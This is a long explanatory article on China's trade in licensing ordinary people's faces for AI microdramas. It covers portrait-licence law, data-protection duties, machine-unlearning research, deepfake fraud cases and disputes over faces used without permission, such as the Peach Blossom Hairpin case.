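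A Guangzhou lawyer surnamed Wang told Tang that one vague clause can make a face permanently available for any use, anywhere. In court, a vague clause should have nearly the opposite effect. Wang's warning better describes what happens before a dispute reaches court, when the producer acts on the broad reading without the seller's knowledge.

Article 1021 helps sellers less when a clause is broad but clear. 新京报 obtained one platform's template, which covers AI modelling, virtual characters, acting, editing, promotion, commercial operation and "all related scenes". Sellers who sign it also agree not to claim that the platform or its partners have infringed their portrait, voice, name or other personality rights by using their image within that scope.

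Dai Yue, a lawyer who reviewed the template for the newspaper, saw no need for a face licence to deal with names or voices. A minor character doesn't use the seller's name, and producers usually dub the voice. She thought the platform was just protecting itself against claims, and that a court might hold the clause void because it is a standard term that excludes the other side's main rights. Under Article 992, nobody can waive a personality right, which gives the seller another argument.

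The voice part of that clause may matter more than Dai suggests. Seedance once produced a near-copy of Pan Tianhong's voice from just a photograph, so a producer could end up with a seller's real voice unintentionally. A seller who had signed the template would then have to overturn the waiver before complaining.

Dai's colleague Zhou Fan expects ordinary people to get the harshest version of such agreements and celebrities with agents to get different terms. China has no established collective bargaining for actors, so they depend on individual deals, court rulings and statements from industry bodies, according to Chambers' *Media & Entertainment 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

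### Ending a licence

Article 1022 has separate rules for licences with and without a clear end date:

| Contract | Who can end it | Reason needed | Compensation under the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date, or an unclear one | Either side, at any time | None | None mentioned |
| Clear fixed term | The person in the portrait | Just cause | For the other side's loss, unless the cause isn't attributable to the person in the portrait |

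In both cases, the person ending the licence must give reasonable advance notice. The article doesn't define "reasonable" or "just cause", which leaves a lot of room for dispute.

In *论肖像许可使用合同的法定解除* (2024), the legal scholar Yang Xianbin proposes a narrow reading of just cause for ending a licence. The seller could end it only if it had caused severe mental harm or was about to, and would have to give at least 60 days' notice. If the seller was responsible for the reason for ending it, they would pay appropriate compensation rather than full damages. Courts could be more generous to the seller, but if they adopted Yang's proposal, embarrassment or a better offer wouldn't be enough to get out of a two-year licence.

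Yang also argues that sellers can choose to rely on the general rules for ending contracts when those apply. These rules cover serious breaches and some late performance, so a seller the producer hasn't paid may not need to prove mental harm.

Article 1022 lets a seller withdraw a licence during its term for just cause, which probably includes the producer vilifying their image. If the contract gives no end date, the seller can cancel it. An unnamed lawyer warned in the Southern Metropolis Daily that people can't withdraw during the term even if their image is vilified, and that a contract without a time limit allows permanent use. The second warning is sounder if the lawyer meant a contract that expressly grants permanent use.

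### Agreeing to scenes in advance

Under the agreement that the Beijing Daily read, a seller "has no right to refuse" a producer's request that fits the scenes approved at sign-up. The approval covers villains, tragic figures and complex characters, as well as suspense, dark subjects and thrillers without extreme violence.

The seller gives up the chance to judge the actual role. Someone who agrees to play "a villain" before a script exists could end up as a comic gangster or a woman who abandons her child. Under the agreement, sellers can still review and refuse requests that involve certain medical and financial content, pornography, violence or false advertising.

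Article 1021 helps the seller if a role doesn't clearly fit an approved category. But the agreement describes its categories in such detail, down to spies and extramarital affairs, that there is less room to read it in the seller's favour. The ban on vilification may also limit the producer, though a seller who has approved villains will struggle to object to being cast as an ordinary one. A seller has a better complaint if the producer makes their face grotesque for a joke, unless they also approved comedy that makes the character ugly.

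The seller can also try to end the whole licence under Article 1022. The "no right to refuse" wording covers individual requests and probably can't remove a right to terminate under the Code. Leaving villains off the list at the start is far easier than any of these options.

### Promising the lowest price

The Beijing Daily also found a platform that made sellers guarantee it the lowest price for their portrait "under the same conditions", so they couldn't license it more cheaply on another platform or in private. The platform could change the price to suit the market, competition or its own strategy, and sellers couldn't demand compensation.

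Suppose the platform lists a face at 800 yuan and nobody buys it. A producer then offers the seller 500 yuan directly for the same use. The seller would have to refuse or break the agreement. Taking the face off the site wouldn't help, because the price promise and a ban on private deals last as long as the agreement does.

Article 1021 may not help the seller, since it deals with clauses on the use of a portrait and this clause is about price. The seller could instead rely on the words "under the same conditions" and argue that a licence for one minor role over three months could reasonably cost less than one for two years of advertising. A seller might also challenge the clause as an unfair standard term, as Dai suggested for the waiver, but a price promise is a more ordinary commercial term than giving up the right to complain.

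The surest way to withdraw is to end the agreement, not just remove the listing. That is easy if the agreement has no clear end date and Article 1022 applies to it. A platform could argue that Article 1022 doesn't apply because the platform is only an agent and its membership agreement isn't a portrait licence. That argument would be weaker for an agreement like 新京报's template, which lets the platform itself use the image.

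### Permanent use in one work

New Claw's drama and game licences are permanent, but each covers only one title. Permanence is the most defensible of the contested terms, because a producer can't easily remake a finished drama when one licence runs out.

The seller still gives up a lot. A student who approves an intimate scene at 20 may be a schoolteacher when a new employer finds it. Prices don't always reflect this risk. Tang describes bundled faces that cost 200 yuan each and come with permanent rights for a single drama.

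It is unclear which half of Article 1022 applies to a permanent licence. The seller can argue that "permanent" means the licence has no end date, so either side may cancel at any time. The producer can argue that "permanent" is a clearly agreed length, so the seller needs just cause to cancel.

The seller's argument looks stronger against a lifetime buyout for any purpose, because otherwise a person could sign away control of their face for decades for 500 yuan. It is weaker against a single finished drama that the producer made in reliance on the licence. The portrait articles also don't specify whether ending a licence requires the producer to remove finished work. Keeping a drama online is arguably continued use, which needs consent, but the producer will answer that the seller granted the licence so that the drama could be made and released.

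### Passing the face to someone else

According to 快科技's *一年500元授权一张脸* (2026), many face agreements contain hidden terms that allow permanent or exclusive use and let the buyer license the portrait to others. The article gives no sample contract, so it is hard to judge how common these terms are. However, the template that 新京报 obtained allows the platform's unnamed "partners" to use the portrait, which could have much the same result.

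A seller who accepts such a clause no longer chooses who uses the face. Alona, a foreign microdrama actress, told 潮新闻 that she knew face licensing was easy money but had avoided it because she feared that one buyer would pass her face to another until it ended up in something illegal.

If the contract doesn't mention resale, a new company needs the seller's consent under Article 1019, and the first buyer can't give it on the seller's behalf. If the contract clearly allows resale, the new company probably has a valid licence, but only for the uses the seller approved. For example, a producer with the right to use a seller's face in one romance can't sell an advertiser the right to use it to promote medicine.

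Finding the new user is harder than proving the infringement, because the seller's contract names only the first buyer and copied portraits carry no record of who has them. Under Article 995, sellers who find out late can still ask a court to stop the infringement or order an apology, since there is no time limit on those requests, but claims for money do have one.

### An example: 500 yuan and no end date

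Suppose a woman accepts 500 yuan for the use of her face "in AI short dramas". The contract doesn't give an end date, list any roles or mention resale. Two months later she finds her double playing a mother-in-law who poisons a child, and she wants it to stop.

She could first argue that the licence doesn't cover the role. But the contract allows short dramas in general, and villains are common in them, so Article 1021 probably isn't enough by itself. Her case would be stronger if the recruiter had sent messages promising her the role of a kindly shopkeeper, or if the producer had distorted her face to make the character repulsive, which could count as vilification under Article 1019.

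She doesn't need to win that argument to end the licence, though. Because the licence has no end date, she can give notice under Article 1022 without proving that the role harmed her. She should give notice in writing and keep a copy. The article doesn't mention compensation for this kind of termination, so the producer would need another legal basis to demand it.

A long notice period could let a producer keep making dramas with the licensed face. If a court borrowed Yang's 60 days, which are meant for fixed-term contracts, notice given on 1 December would take effect on 30 January. A producer who makes a drama in five days could finish another 12 while the licence was still valid. A court might accept a much shorter period for a producer who can replace a character quickly with AI, but the Code doesn't specify a length.

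After the licence ends, the producer can't put her in anything new. It is less clear whether the producer can keep streaming the existing drama. She can argue that streaming it is a continuing use of her portrait, and the producer can argue that it made the drama lawfully. The producer might still agree to regenerate her scenes, especially if she is a minor character.

If the same contract had run for two years, she would need just cause to leave, which on Yang's reading means showing that she had suffered severe mental harm or was about to. If replacing her cost the producer 2,000 yuan, she might also owe up to four times her fee. She shouldn't owe anything if she left because the producer had vilified her, since that would be the producer's fault. Her actual contract is easier to leave because it has no end date, even though the omission looks like its worst feature.

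If the producer had broken the contract, she could sue for breach and, under Article 996, still claim for severe emotional distress. In an urgent case, Article 997 lets her ask a court to stop the use before it causes irreparable harm. But few people would sue over 500 yuan. A clear written notice that the producer knows would probably succeed may be more useful to her than the right to sue. She also has a separate legal right to withdraw her consent to the processing of her face data.

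### Who ends up using the face

In a Rest of World report summarised by The Next Web, Yile Deng, a Beijing lawyer who handles disputes over AI likenesses, said terms are often too vague for sellers to tell who will use their faces or why. She considers legal marketplaces a step forward, but says people effectively lose long-term control of their faces once they are in one. Xu Fang, a 21-year-old model in Shanghai, won't license his face because he fears that AI could change it or portray him in degrading ways.

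Writing for the Lowy Institute, the media researcher Joanne Kuai asks whether a face licensed for one advertisement could later appear in 100, in a political drama or in a sexualised form. A producer with permission for one advertisement has no right to make others, so Kuai's view that local laws haven't caught up with indefinite reuse goes too far. The technology does allow such reuse, because a producer can use the same photographs any number of times.

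Kuai's point about money is stronger. The Civil Code doesn't entitle sellers to a further payment when a licensed face earns more than anyone expected. If someone accepts 300 yuan for a year of product videos, the agency could legally make 100 videos, which works out at 3 yuan each, or 1,000, which works out at 0.3 yuan each. The agency keeps the profit, while the seller's neighbours may recognise her in a video selling slimming tea. Kuai suggests that continued commercial use might require fresh consent or more pay.

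New Claw and the platform that Liu Xiao co-founded have partial answers. New Claw's rule that a licence doesn't extend to sequels, new uses or new users addresses Kuai's example of one advertisement becoming 100, and sets a clear limit that a seller could show a court. But New Claw calls itself an intermediary that doesn't own its members' portrait rights, so the seller may still have to take action against a producer who ignores the rule.

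Liu's platform comes closer to answering Deng, because its sellers know which producer is asking and approve each project. But the full pictures still leave the platform after a sale. Liu told the Southern Metropolis Daily that if a producer oversteps a licence, the company will use its records to demand that the producer stop and to hold it responsible. Good records make a breach easier to prove, but someone has to notice it first.

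Liu agrees with much of the criticism as it applies to the rest of the trade. He says companies often pay a few hundred yuan for a very broad agreement, and later nobody can explain who used the face, where, for how long, or whether it was used to train a model. Per-project approval doesn't help people who sign that kind of contract through a chat group.

Lawyers' suggestions for a better contract mostly concern what happens after the first use. Zheng Wei told the Beijing Daily that the contract should state what a producer can't do, and require a second confirmation for major changes to the person's image or content not disclosed at signing. He also recommends that sellers secure the right to check the accounts, which is essential if they are due a share of revenue. Zhang Xiaomei, a Guangdong lawyer, told 潮新闻 that sellers should check whether derivative works need new permission. Xiao recommends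 a right for the seller alone to end the contract.

Some agencies already offer more detailed terms. Chambers describes contracts at Yuxiao Media, a talent agency, that define how AI may use a performer's features, acting style and voice. Performers receive a base fee plus a share linked to viewing and advertising income, which partly addresses Kuai's complaint about value. According to 潮新闻, the agency had signed six AI actors by June, including some well-known streamers, so these terms may not be available to a student with no followers.

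### When the face recommends a product

Advertising carries a legal risk for the seller that a drama role doesn't. The unnamed lawyer in the Southern Metropolis Daily warned that sellers could be legally responsible for the endorsement if a company uses their AI double to promote a product they have never tried.

China's Advertising Law treats a person who recommends a product using their own name or image as an endorser, and endorsers may not recommend goods they haven't used. If a false advertisement for a product that affects people's life or health harms a buyer, the endorser can be jointly liable with the advertiser. For other products, an endorser is jointly liable only if they knew or should have known that the advertisement was false.

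An ordinary face seller may not be an endorser. An unnamed woman holding a bottle of shampoo looks more like a hired model, and trust in her in particular isn't why viewers buy it. The risk of being treated as an endorser is higher for an influencer whom followers recognise, or if the double says "I've used this for three months" in the seller's own voice. So an influencer who licenses a face to an advertiser for 500 yuan could be taking on much more risk than a stranger who gets the same fee.

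The seller can argue that they didn't make the recommendation and never saw the script. That argument is good if the licence covered only dramas, but weaker if the seller agreed to product videos without asking to review them. Li Yi, who accepted 300 yuan for a year as a digital salesperson, recorded her voice as well as her face, so she is more exposed than someone who sold three photographs for a costume drama.

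A seller has good reason to exclude health products and financial offers from the licence. According to the 钛媒体 article about Li, CCTV exposed a scheme in November that used AI-generated antique-appraisal videos to draw older people into livestreams, where nearly 1,000 lost more than 10 million yuan in total. No evidence links those videos to licensed faces, but a seller who had approved "online sales" with no other limits would struggle to explain appearing in a similar one.

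Wang advises sellers to ban false advertising in the contract and state who pays if the buyer breaks the rule. A seller could also insist on approving each product and forbid any claim of personal use. Such a clause may not protect the seller from an injured customer's claim, but it would give the seller grounds to recover any compensation paid from the company that made the video. The seller can use those grounds only if the company still exists and the seller knows its name.

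## What happens to the face data

Someone who joins a face-licensing platform gives it both permission to use their likeness and data that can identify them. China's Civil Code governs the portrait licence, while the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) governs the photographs, identity details and other data that companies hold about the seller. Sellers can withdraw their consent under the second law, but doing so won't recover every copy of their data.

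Face-recognition software can identify a person from a clear portrait. Anyone who has the file can look for the same person elsewhere online, or try to pass as them in an app that accepts a face as proof of identity. People can't change their face after a leak the way they can change a password, a problem that Li raises in the Global Times.

### What platforms collect and who holds it

| Data | Example | Who receives it |
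|---|---|---|
| Name, identity card number and phone number | New Claw | The platform |
| Photographs of both sides of the identity card | ActID | The platform |
| Liveness check | New Claw | The platform, possibly through a verification company |
| High-resolution pictures from several angles | New Claw | The capture point, the platform and each buyer |
| Short videos and a voice recording | The recruiter who paid Li Yi 300 yuan | The recruiter and probably the client |

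A buyer needs the pictures but not the identity number, so a careful platform would keep them apart. Liu Xiao told the Southern Metropolis Daily that ActID manages identity details, face files and public profiles separately within the company, though outsiders have only his word for this. If he is right, a thief who copied the portraits wouldn't automatically get the identity cards.

New Claw published less about how it stores face data. In September, 新京报 found that New Claw's website didn't explain who ran the capture points, who kept the data, or how long they kept it before destroying it. The company advertised monitoring and evidence collection, but those services deal with misuse after a sale. If outside studios run some of the 14 capture points, the original photographs may also be on the studios' cameras and computers. The law requires contractors to return or delete personal data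 when their contract ends.

Some platforms collect far more images than they need, including video, according to *AI短剧带火“人脸授权”生意，交易平台从开始就要严防黑产渗透* (2026), a Cover News commentary by Jiang Jingjing. Jiang worries that the platforms could become databases for criminals. Side views are easy to justify because a three-view sheet needs them, but video is harder to justify if the buyer will use only still pictures, since the law limits collection to the minimum needed for the stated purpose.

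### Consent to each use and each recipient

The law defines sensitive personal information as data whose leak or illegal use could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property, and gives biometric data as an example. In guidance from January 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, listed facial images as biometric information, according to Zhou in *China PIPL*. The CAC also cited a national standard that classes photographs of identity cards as sensitive. Given this guidance, a platform would have a weak argument that an ordinary portrait isn't biometric until software measures it.

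A company may process sensitive data only for a specific purpose, when necessary and under strict protection. It must explain why it needs the data and how the processing could affect the person. It also needs separate consent, so accepting the terms of service isn't enough. If the purpose changes, the company has to ask again. For example, a platform that collected portraits to sell to drama producers would need new consent before training a model on them.

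Article 23 may be the hardest rule for these platforms to follow. Before giving personal data to another company that will decide how to use it, a platform must tell the person the company's name, its contact details and what it will do with the data, and then get separate consent. ActID's system of approving each project fits this rule well.

The agreement that the Beijing Daily read doesn't fit it. Once a seller has ticked a type of scene, the platform doesn't ask them to confirm each matching request, so a seller who ticked "villains" in July, for example, can't have known the name of a producer who applied in September.

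The platform could argue that it doesn't need consent for each delivery. Article 13 allows processing without consent when it is necessary to perform a contract with the person, and a seller joins so that producers can get the pictures. Whether that exception covers sharing sensitive data is debatable. Even if it does, the platform must still tell the seller who will receive the files.

Platforms often describe themselves as intermediaries that don't own anyone's face. Lai Yuexu of the Hangzhou Internet Court argues in Legal Daily's *警惕“卖脸兼职”背后的法律风险* (2026) that they may also be processors of personal information, with duties of their own. This is surely true of a company that collects and stores the photographs and controls the downloads. Lai adds that courts in some data cases have presumed the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise. This would help a seller who can't find out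 how a leak happened inside a platform.

Lai also distinguishes licensing face data from selling it. A court would very probably hold a sale void as contrary to public order, and illegally selling personal information can be a crime in serious cases. The popular phrase "selling one's face" therefore describes something much riskier than the platforms say they do.

### Whether the face-recognition rules apply

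China also has special rules for face recognition, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), in force since 1 June 2025. They cover technology that uses facial information to distinguish a person's identity. The law firm Hunton reads them the same way in *China Releases New Rules Regarding the Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). On that definition, they reach only part of what a face-licensing platform does:

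| Activity | Do the rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Comparing a seller's live face with an identity photograph | Yes |
| Checking only that a live person is in front of the camera | Probably not |
| Using face recognition to search the internet for a seller's face | Yes |
| Showing portraits in a catalogue | No |
| Generating a character from portraits | No |

Where the rules apply, the platform must assess the risks beforehand and keep the assessment and its processing records for at least three years. It can't make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would work. Facial information must stay on the device that captured it unless the person separately agrees to its transmission or another law allows it. A platform that checks faces over the internet will normally need that agreement.

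Companies must register with the authorities once they have stored facial information on 100,000 people through face recognition. Mirafans and ActID have reported far fewer users, so this requirement is unlikely to affect either soon.

The search for unauthorized uses of sellers' faces, which platforms advertise as protection, may be the most intrusive part of their business. To find one seller in other people's videos, the software has to examine the faces of people who never joined the platform and aren't covered by the seller's consent.

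The face-recognition rules exempt research and algorithm training. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, calls this a loophole that appears to allow unrestricted use of face recognition for those purposes. It is less of a loophole for this trade, because a company that trains a video model on sellers' portraits still has to comply with the Personal Information Protection Law.

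### Trying to leave a platform

Companies must provide a convenient way to withdraw consent. When the Beijing Daily tested four platforms, its reporter got clear instructions for signing up but couldn't find an option to close the account on any of them, even after checking the settings and profile pages. Several of the agreements said users could apply to close their accounts. The reporter asked one platform how to do this and had received no answer when the article appeared on 7 September. That platform's website gave no customer-service number and an incomplete address, "Chaoyang District, Beijing, xxx".

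Closing an account isn't quite the same as withdrawing consent, so a platform with no button for closing an account could still let people withdraw consent by email. But the law requires a company to give its name and contact details before it processes anyone's data, and a seller can't easily send a formal notice if those details are given as "xxx".

A seller may have to negotiate with the platform to end a contract early, but can withdraw consent to data processing without the platform's agreement.

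Under Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law, the platform should delete a seller's data when the seller withdraws consent, without waiting for a request. If deletion is technically difficult, the platform may keep the data but can only store and protect it. If it rejects a seller's request, it must give reasons, and the seller can then sue. Sellers can also ask for a copy of their data to find out what the platform has before requesting deletion.

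Close relatives can ask for a dead person's data to be deleted, unless that person made other arrangements. This could matter in a trade where buyers value older faces. Li reports that the veteran actor You Benchang licensed his likeness and voice for an AI drama before he died.

Some records will remain for legitimate reasons, such as proof that the seller once granted a licence. New Claw advertises that it records evidence on a blockchain, where entries are hard to erase. Such systems can record a hash, a short code calculated from a file, instead of the file itself. The hash can later show that the file existed but doesn't contain the face, so the photographs can still be deleted. If New Claw put the portraits themselves on a blockchain, it would have great difficulty deleting them when a seller asked to leave.

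A platform could also close while it still holds its sellers' face data. ActID, for example, probably earns very little in commission for a company that has to protect thousands of people's identity details. The law requires a company to erase personal data when it stops providing its service. If it transfers the data because of a merger or bankruptcy, it must tell people who is receiving it, and the recipient takes on the same duties.

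### Files already with a producer

Taking down a listing does not delete the files a producer has already downloaded. Lai warns that even when a platform allows withdrawal, it is often hard to control how the licensee uses a face afterwards or how far the pictures spread. The seller should therefore send the withdrawal to the producer as well as the platform. To do that, the seller needs to know the producer's name, which is one reason Article 23 matters.

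The producer may have copies of the seller's photographs on an editor's computer, in cloud storage and with the company that provides the video model. If the producer used Seedance, ByteDance also issued a code after the seller's liveness check. Deleting the photographs from the producer's computer wouldn't necessarily cancel that code, so the seller should ask for its removal too.

Staff at one platform told the Beijing Daily that they put a "hash fingerprint" into facial features to help trace misuse. An ordinary hash can identify an exact copy of a leaked file, but it changes when someone crops or resizes the picture, and it wouldn't match a newly generated drama. The staff may have meant an invisible watermark, which can survive some editing, though a video model might not reproduce it.

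Withdrawing consent also doesn't make earlier lawful processing unlawful, so the producer did nothing wrong by making a drama while the consent was valid. It is less certain whether the producer can keep streaming the drama. The law counts storing and disclosing data as processing, so a seller could argue that each further day of streaming needs consent. The producer would answer that it finished using the face data when it finished the drama. The Civil Code leaves much the same question open for portraits.

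The data law may give the seller an easier way out of a fixed-term licence. The Civil Code requires just cause to end one early, whereas anyone can withdraw consent to data processing without giving a reason. The licence would be of little use to a producer that could no longer use the photographs, but the producer might still claim compensation for breach of contract. A seller who has received 500 yuan has reason to consider that possibility before withdrawing mid-production.

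### Removing a face from a model

If the producer used the photographs only as reference images, they never changed the video model's weights, so deleting the photographs and any saved features should be enough. However, a dishonest producer could still recreate the character without the original files by using a clear frame from the finished drama as a new reference image.

Removing a person's likeness from a model fine-tuned on them is also fairly easy if the producer kept the changes separate. With LoRA, the producer can delete the small set of added weights that contains the likeness, which leaves the original weights unchanged. If the producer merged the two and saved only the result, it has to delete the whole adapted model and go back to the original. In both cases, it has to find and delete every copy.

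Removing one person from a large model trained on many people's photographs is much harder. Deleting the photographs afterwards doesn't change the model's weights. The company could retrain the model without them, but few companies would pay for that for the sake of one seller. Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer, told Li that the effects of misuse may continue after withdrawal if the data has been used in training.

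Researchers are looking for methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, to change a trained model so it no longer generates a particular person's face. *PIU* (2026) describes one for Arc2Face, a model that generates faces from identity vectors. The method retrains only a small set of layers especially sensitive to identity. In tests on several people, it suppressed the target's face while keeping other people's faces realistic and consistent. The paper calls this kind of unlearning "largely unexplored".

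*IREU* (2026) works on generators that make portraits from an uploaded photograph and a written prompt. It compares a photograph of the target with a face-swapped version to find which features identify the person. It then changes only the image encoder, which turns the photograph into numbers. Other people's photographs should still produce faithful portraits.

Both methods deal with systems that can depict someone from a face supplied at the time of use, even if that person wasn't in the training data. This kind of unlearning works more like blocking a seller's face than deleting their data. A video service could use it to honour a withdrawal, although rejecting uploads that match the seller's face would be simpler. Neither unlearning nor rejecting uploads would stop a producer who runs an unmodified model on its own computers.

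Results from tests on famous people may not apply to ordinary sellers. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an experiment in making a model unlearn Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt. For each star, the researchers generated 64 images from prompts that included the star's name. They edited each image to match a prompt with only "a woman" or "a man", and used the pairs to train the model away from the star's identity. They then tried 64 new prompts and used celebrity-recognition software to check whether the star still appeared.

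That test works because the model connects the name "Brad Pitt" with a face and the software recognises him. The model probably has no such link for a bank employee who sold seven licences, and celebrity-recognition software wouldn't recognise him. His features could have influenced the weights without any prompt reliably reproducing his face. In that case he has less to fear from the model, but it is also harder to prove that a company trained on his photographs or later removed their influence.

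It is also unclear whether suppression would count as deletion under Article 47. A company could argue that deletion is technically difficult and that it has stopped using the person's data. The seller could reply that the company still makes money from a model trained partly on their photographs. The law's exception makes most sense for a file that a company can lock away, which it can't do with one person's contribution to a model in daily use.

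### What New Claw's promise on training covers

In its 8 October statement, New Claw said its current licences don't include model training. Taken literally, this also rules out fine-tuning a model on one seller's pictures for a licensed drama. The buyer would have to use the pictures as references instead.

Some buyers may expect to fine-tune a model on the faces they license. An employee of an AI comic-drama company told 显微故事 that a studio that buys a licensed portrait only has to make a few adjustments with a model. The Chinese word for "adjustments" can also mean fine-tuning, though the employee may have meant ordinary changes to a character. New Claw should still clarify whether its exclusion covers a small model made for one role.

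A seller can check whether the licence document contains the exclusion, and a buyer can do so before paying, but neither can see what another company does with the files after downloading them. If a model produced the seller's face in response to their name or a special word, that would be good evidence of training. A face that only looked similar wouldn't prove much. Studios are also unlikely to let strangers test their private models.

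The promise is still useful because it makes unauthorised training a breach that the seller can cite. Zheng Wei, a lawyer, told the Beijing Daily that training a model on someone's face without consent may infringe their rights over personal information even if nobody could recognise them in the results. He recommends that contracts specify how the producer will stop using a model and delete the data after the seller withdraws. He also wants video platforms to preserve records of uploads and model use when they receive a complaint. A court or regulator could then inspect those records.

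### The three minors on ActID

A 新京报 reporter found three minors on ActID, two aged 16 and one aged 17, by filtering the catalogue by age. ActID's consent form bars people under 18 from even submitting identity documents and portraits. It also requires separate rules and a consent document for guardians if the platform ever admits minors.

ActID should have been able to catch listings of minors, since sellers upload their identity cards and a Chinese identity number contains the holder's date of birth. The ages in the catalogue could be wrong, in which case the age filter that producers rely on doesn't work. The other two platforms in the investigation didn't show ages, so the reporters couldn't tell whether those platforms had listed minors too.

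The Personal Information Protection Law requires a guardian's consent only for children under 14. The lawyers Dai Yue and Zhou Fan told 新京报 that 16- and 17-year-olds can therefore consent to the processing of their own face data. They questioned whether teenagers understand what they are agreeing to, and whether platforms should explain more or add another confirmation step.

Consent to data processing doesn't settle whether the licence itself is valid. Under the Civil Code, a 16-year-old who lives mainly on their own earnings counts as an adult for making contracts. Other teenagers generally need a parent or guardian to approve a contract that isn't suited to their age and understanding. A student's permanent licence for a drama could well be such a contract, so the parents might be able to refuse approval even after the producer has paid.

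### Fraud with copied faces

Criminals were using copied faces long before the licensing platforms opened. In a case that became public in 2021, Shanghai prosecutors accused two people of buying high-definition portraits and identity details, then animating the pictures to pass a tax system's face check. The pair issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan. A few good photographs, combined with identity details, were enough to make the fake faces blink and nod.

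Other criminals use a copied face to deceive a person. In April 2023 a man in Fujian province transferred 4.3 million yuan after a video call from someone who used AI to imitate his friend's face and voice, according to police in the city of Baotou. The bank stopped most of the money. A licensed face would be useful for this kind of fraud only if the criminal also knew who the seller's friends and relatives were and how to reach them.

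Stolen face data sold for 0.5 yuan per face on illegal websites, according to a People's Daily report reprinted in April 2025 as *人脸信息安全保护有了新办法*. A fraudster therefore has little reason to pay 500 yuan for a single licensed portrait. The report also described criminals who combined leaked faces with AI face-swapping, including a gang that police in Zhejiang found advertising on an overseas platform in summer 2024.

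The platforms' databases are a more attractive target because they connect clear portraits with real names, identity numbers and phone numbers. The cases above all began before the 2026 platforms existed, so they show what criminals can do with such data but not that a platform has leaked any. The added risk also depends on the seller. Yan Ziqi, the campus influencer, told the Southern Metropolis Daily that having a likeness stolen wouldn't matter much. Influencers' faces are already easy to copy from social media, unlike their identity cards.

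The risk that a recruiter is fake may be the easiest to overlook. Some recruiters ask for a picture of the seller holding an identity card, as well as photographs, video and a voice recording like those Li Yi supplied. Legitimate buyers have reasons to request each of these, but together they are close to what a criminal would need to impersonate someone. A fraudster could collect them all by posting a job advertisement, without paying the seller the 300 yuan.

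## Faces used without permission, and the response of courts and regulators

Some people only learn that they have appeared in an AI microdrama when a fan or friend tells them. Courts have begun ruling against producers, and Hongguo says it now stops most suspect dramas before release. Both responses work better for stars than for ordinary people, because somebody has to recognise the face first.

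### *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*

Christine Li, a 26-year-old model and influencer in Hangzhou who works under the name Qihai, heard from fans in March 2026 that she was in a costume drama on Hongguo. The character with her face slapped women and mistreated animals. "It was clearly me," she told the news agency AFP, whose fullest account ran in The Star as *When imitation is not the best flattery*. She recognised photographs that she had taken two years earlier and posted on social media. The Beijing Daily's *AI短剧何以“一张脸演百剧”？* (2026) instead traces the likeness to a video she made in 2024 about moles as beauty marks.

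The character's husband looked like Baicai, a pseudonymous stylist who specialises in traditional Chinese clothing and make-up. Baicai had posted pictures of himself in costume on Xiaohongshu. The drama portrayed the husband as a greedy, lecherous villain, and Baicai worried about how that would affect his work. Both people showed AFP their original pictures beside the characters, and the agency found a strong resemblance.

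The drama had drawn more than 40 million views by then, according to Newsgd's *Outcry over AI images in drama series*. Legal Daily's *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责* (2026) gives the same figure for the show's "heat", a term for popularity that may not mean views.

After Li and Baicai complained publicly, the series stayed online for days while someone quietly replaced the two characters. A live-action producer would have needed a reshoot, but a producer using AI can remove a disputed face almost at once. People who find their double in a series may therefore lose the evidence if they complain before recording the episodes.

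Hongguo reviewed the complaint for 72 hours and found that the producer couldn't prove it had used the material properly, according to TechNode's *ByteDance short drama platform responds to AI face theft claims* (2026). The platform then removed the whole series and barred the producer from uploading anything new for 15 days. A studio that makes a drama in five days could finish three more during the ban and upload them afterward.

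Li and Baicai couldn't be sure who had made the drama. It might have been a company linked to a verified Douyin account that had also published the series, or another company named as the producer in an official filing system. Li's lawyer, Yijie Zhao, said producers could hide by registering temporary companies, and that some allegedly used overseas servers. Since April, makers of AI animations have had to register for a licence. This should at least let victims identify the company responsible, though the company may have no money by the time a court rules.

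In April, Li planned to sue the makers and Hongguo, while Baicai had taken no legal action. Baicai later sued, and the two sides settled before trial, Legal Daily reported on 20 November. Li's case was still in progress at that date.

Lawyers told AFP that compensation in a case like Li's was unlikely to be large, because an ordinary person's likeness has limited commercial value. The licensing trade may reduce awards further, because defendants can cite a market price of a few hundred yuan. Li can argue that her loss is much larger than an unpaid licence fee, since she models for a living and fears that clients will avoid someone "associated with controversy".

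In June, while waiting for a hearing, Li found faces like hers in advertisements for AI dramas on several platforms. The proportions and even the moles matched, but other details didn't. She suspects that the producer trained a model on her pictures and that China's main AI models can now generate her face for anyone who asks for "a model with a mole".

A simpler explanation is that an advertiser used Li's photographs, or a frame from the drama, as a reference and altered the result slightly. A producer who fine-tunes its own model doesn't change anyone else's. It would be easy to test her theory by entering the prompts she mentions a few hundred times in each popular tool and counting how often her face appears.

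### Where unlicensed faces come from

Studios that steal faces often do so to keep a character looking the same. Lin Xi, who runs an AI drama studio, told the Beijing Daily that the quickest way to stop a character's face from changing is to use photographs of a real person from several angles as a fixed reference. Models and influencers have already posted many such photographs, so the studio doesn't have to generate matching views of an invented face.

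The director Chen Shi told 潮新闻 in June that stealing faces had been very common, and that it had become rarer as companies started buying them. The first claim is believable from someone in the industry. The second is harder to reconcile with the platforms' very low sales, unless most buying happens in private or studios have switched to invented faces.

Sellers on second-hand trading sites offer nearly 500 ready-made "modern character assets" for 19.8 yuan, according to the Southern Metropolis Daily's *普通人的脸也受版权保护，岂能直接盗用* (2026). That is about 0.04 yuan each, less than a ten-thousandth of New Claw's minimum price for a licence. One seller told the newspaper that the pictures had "no copyright restrictions" because they weren't direct copies of photographs. The seller had made them with AI and adjusted them by hand, using face fusion.

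Even if that is true, a buyer would need the consent of anyone recognisable in the pictures. Some of the 500 faces may be lightly altered photographs of real people, and a buyer can't tell which by looking.

The more elaborate form of face fusion breaks up the features of several people and recombines them into a new face. People's Daily Online's *从“换脸”到“融脸”，边界怎么守？* (2026) points out that this appeals to producers who expect complaints, because the new face has no single original to compare it with.

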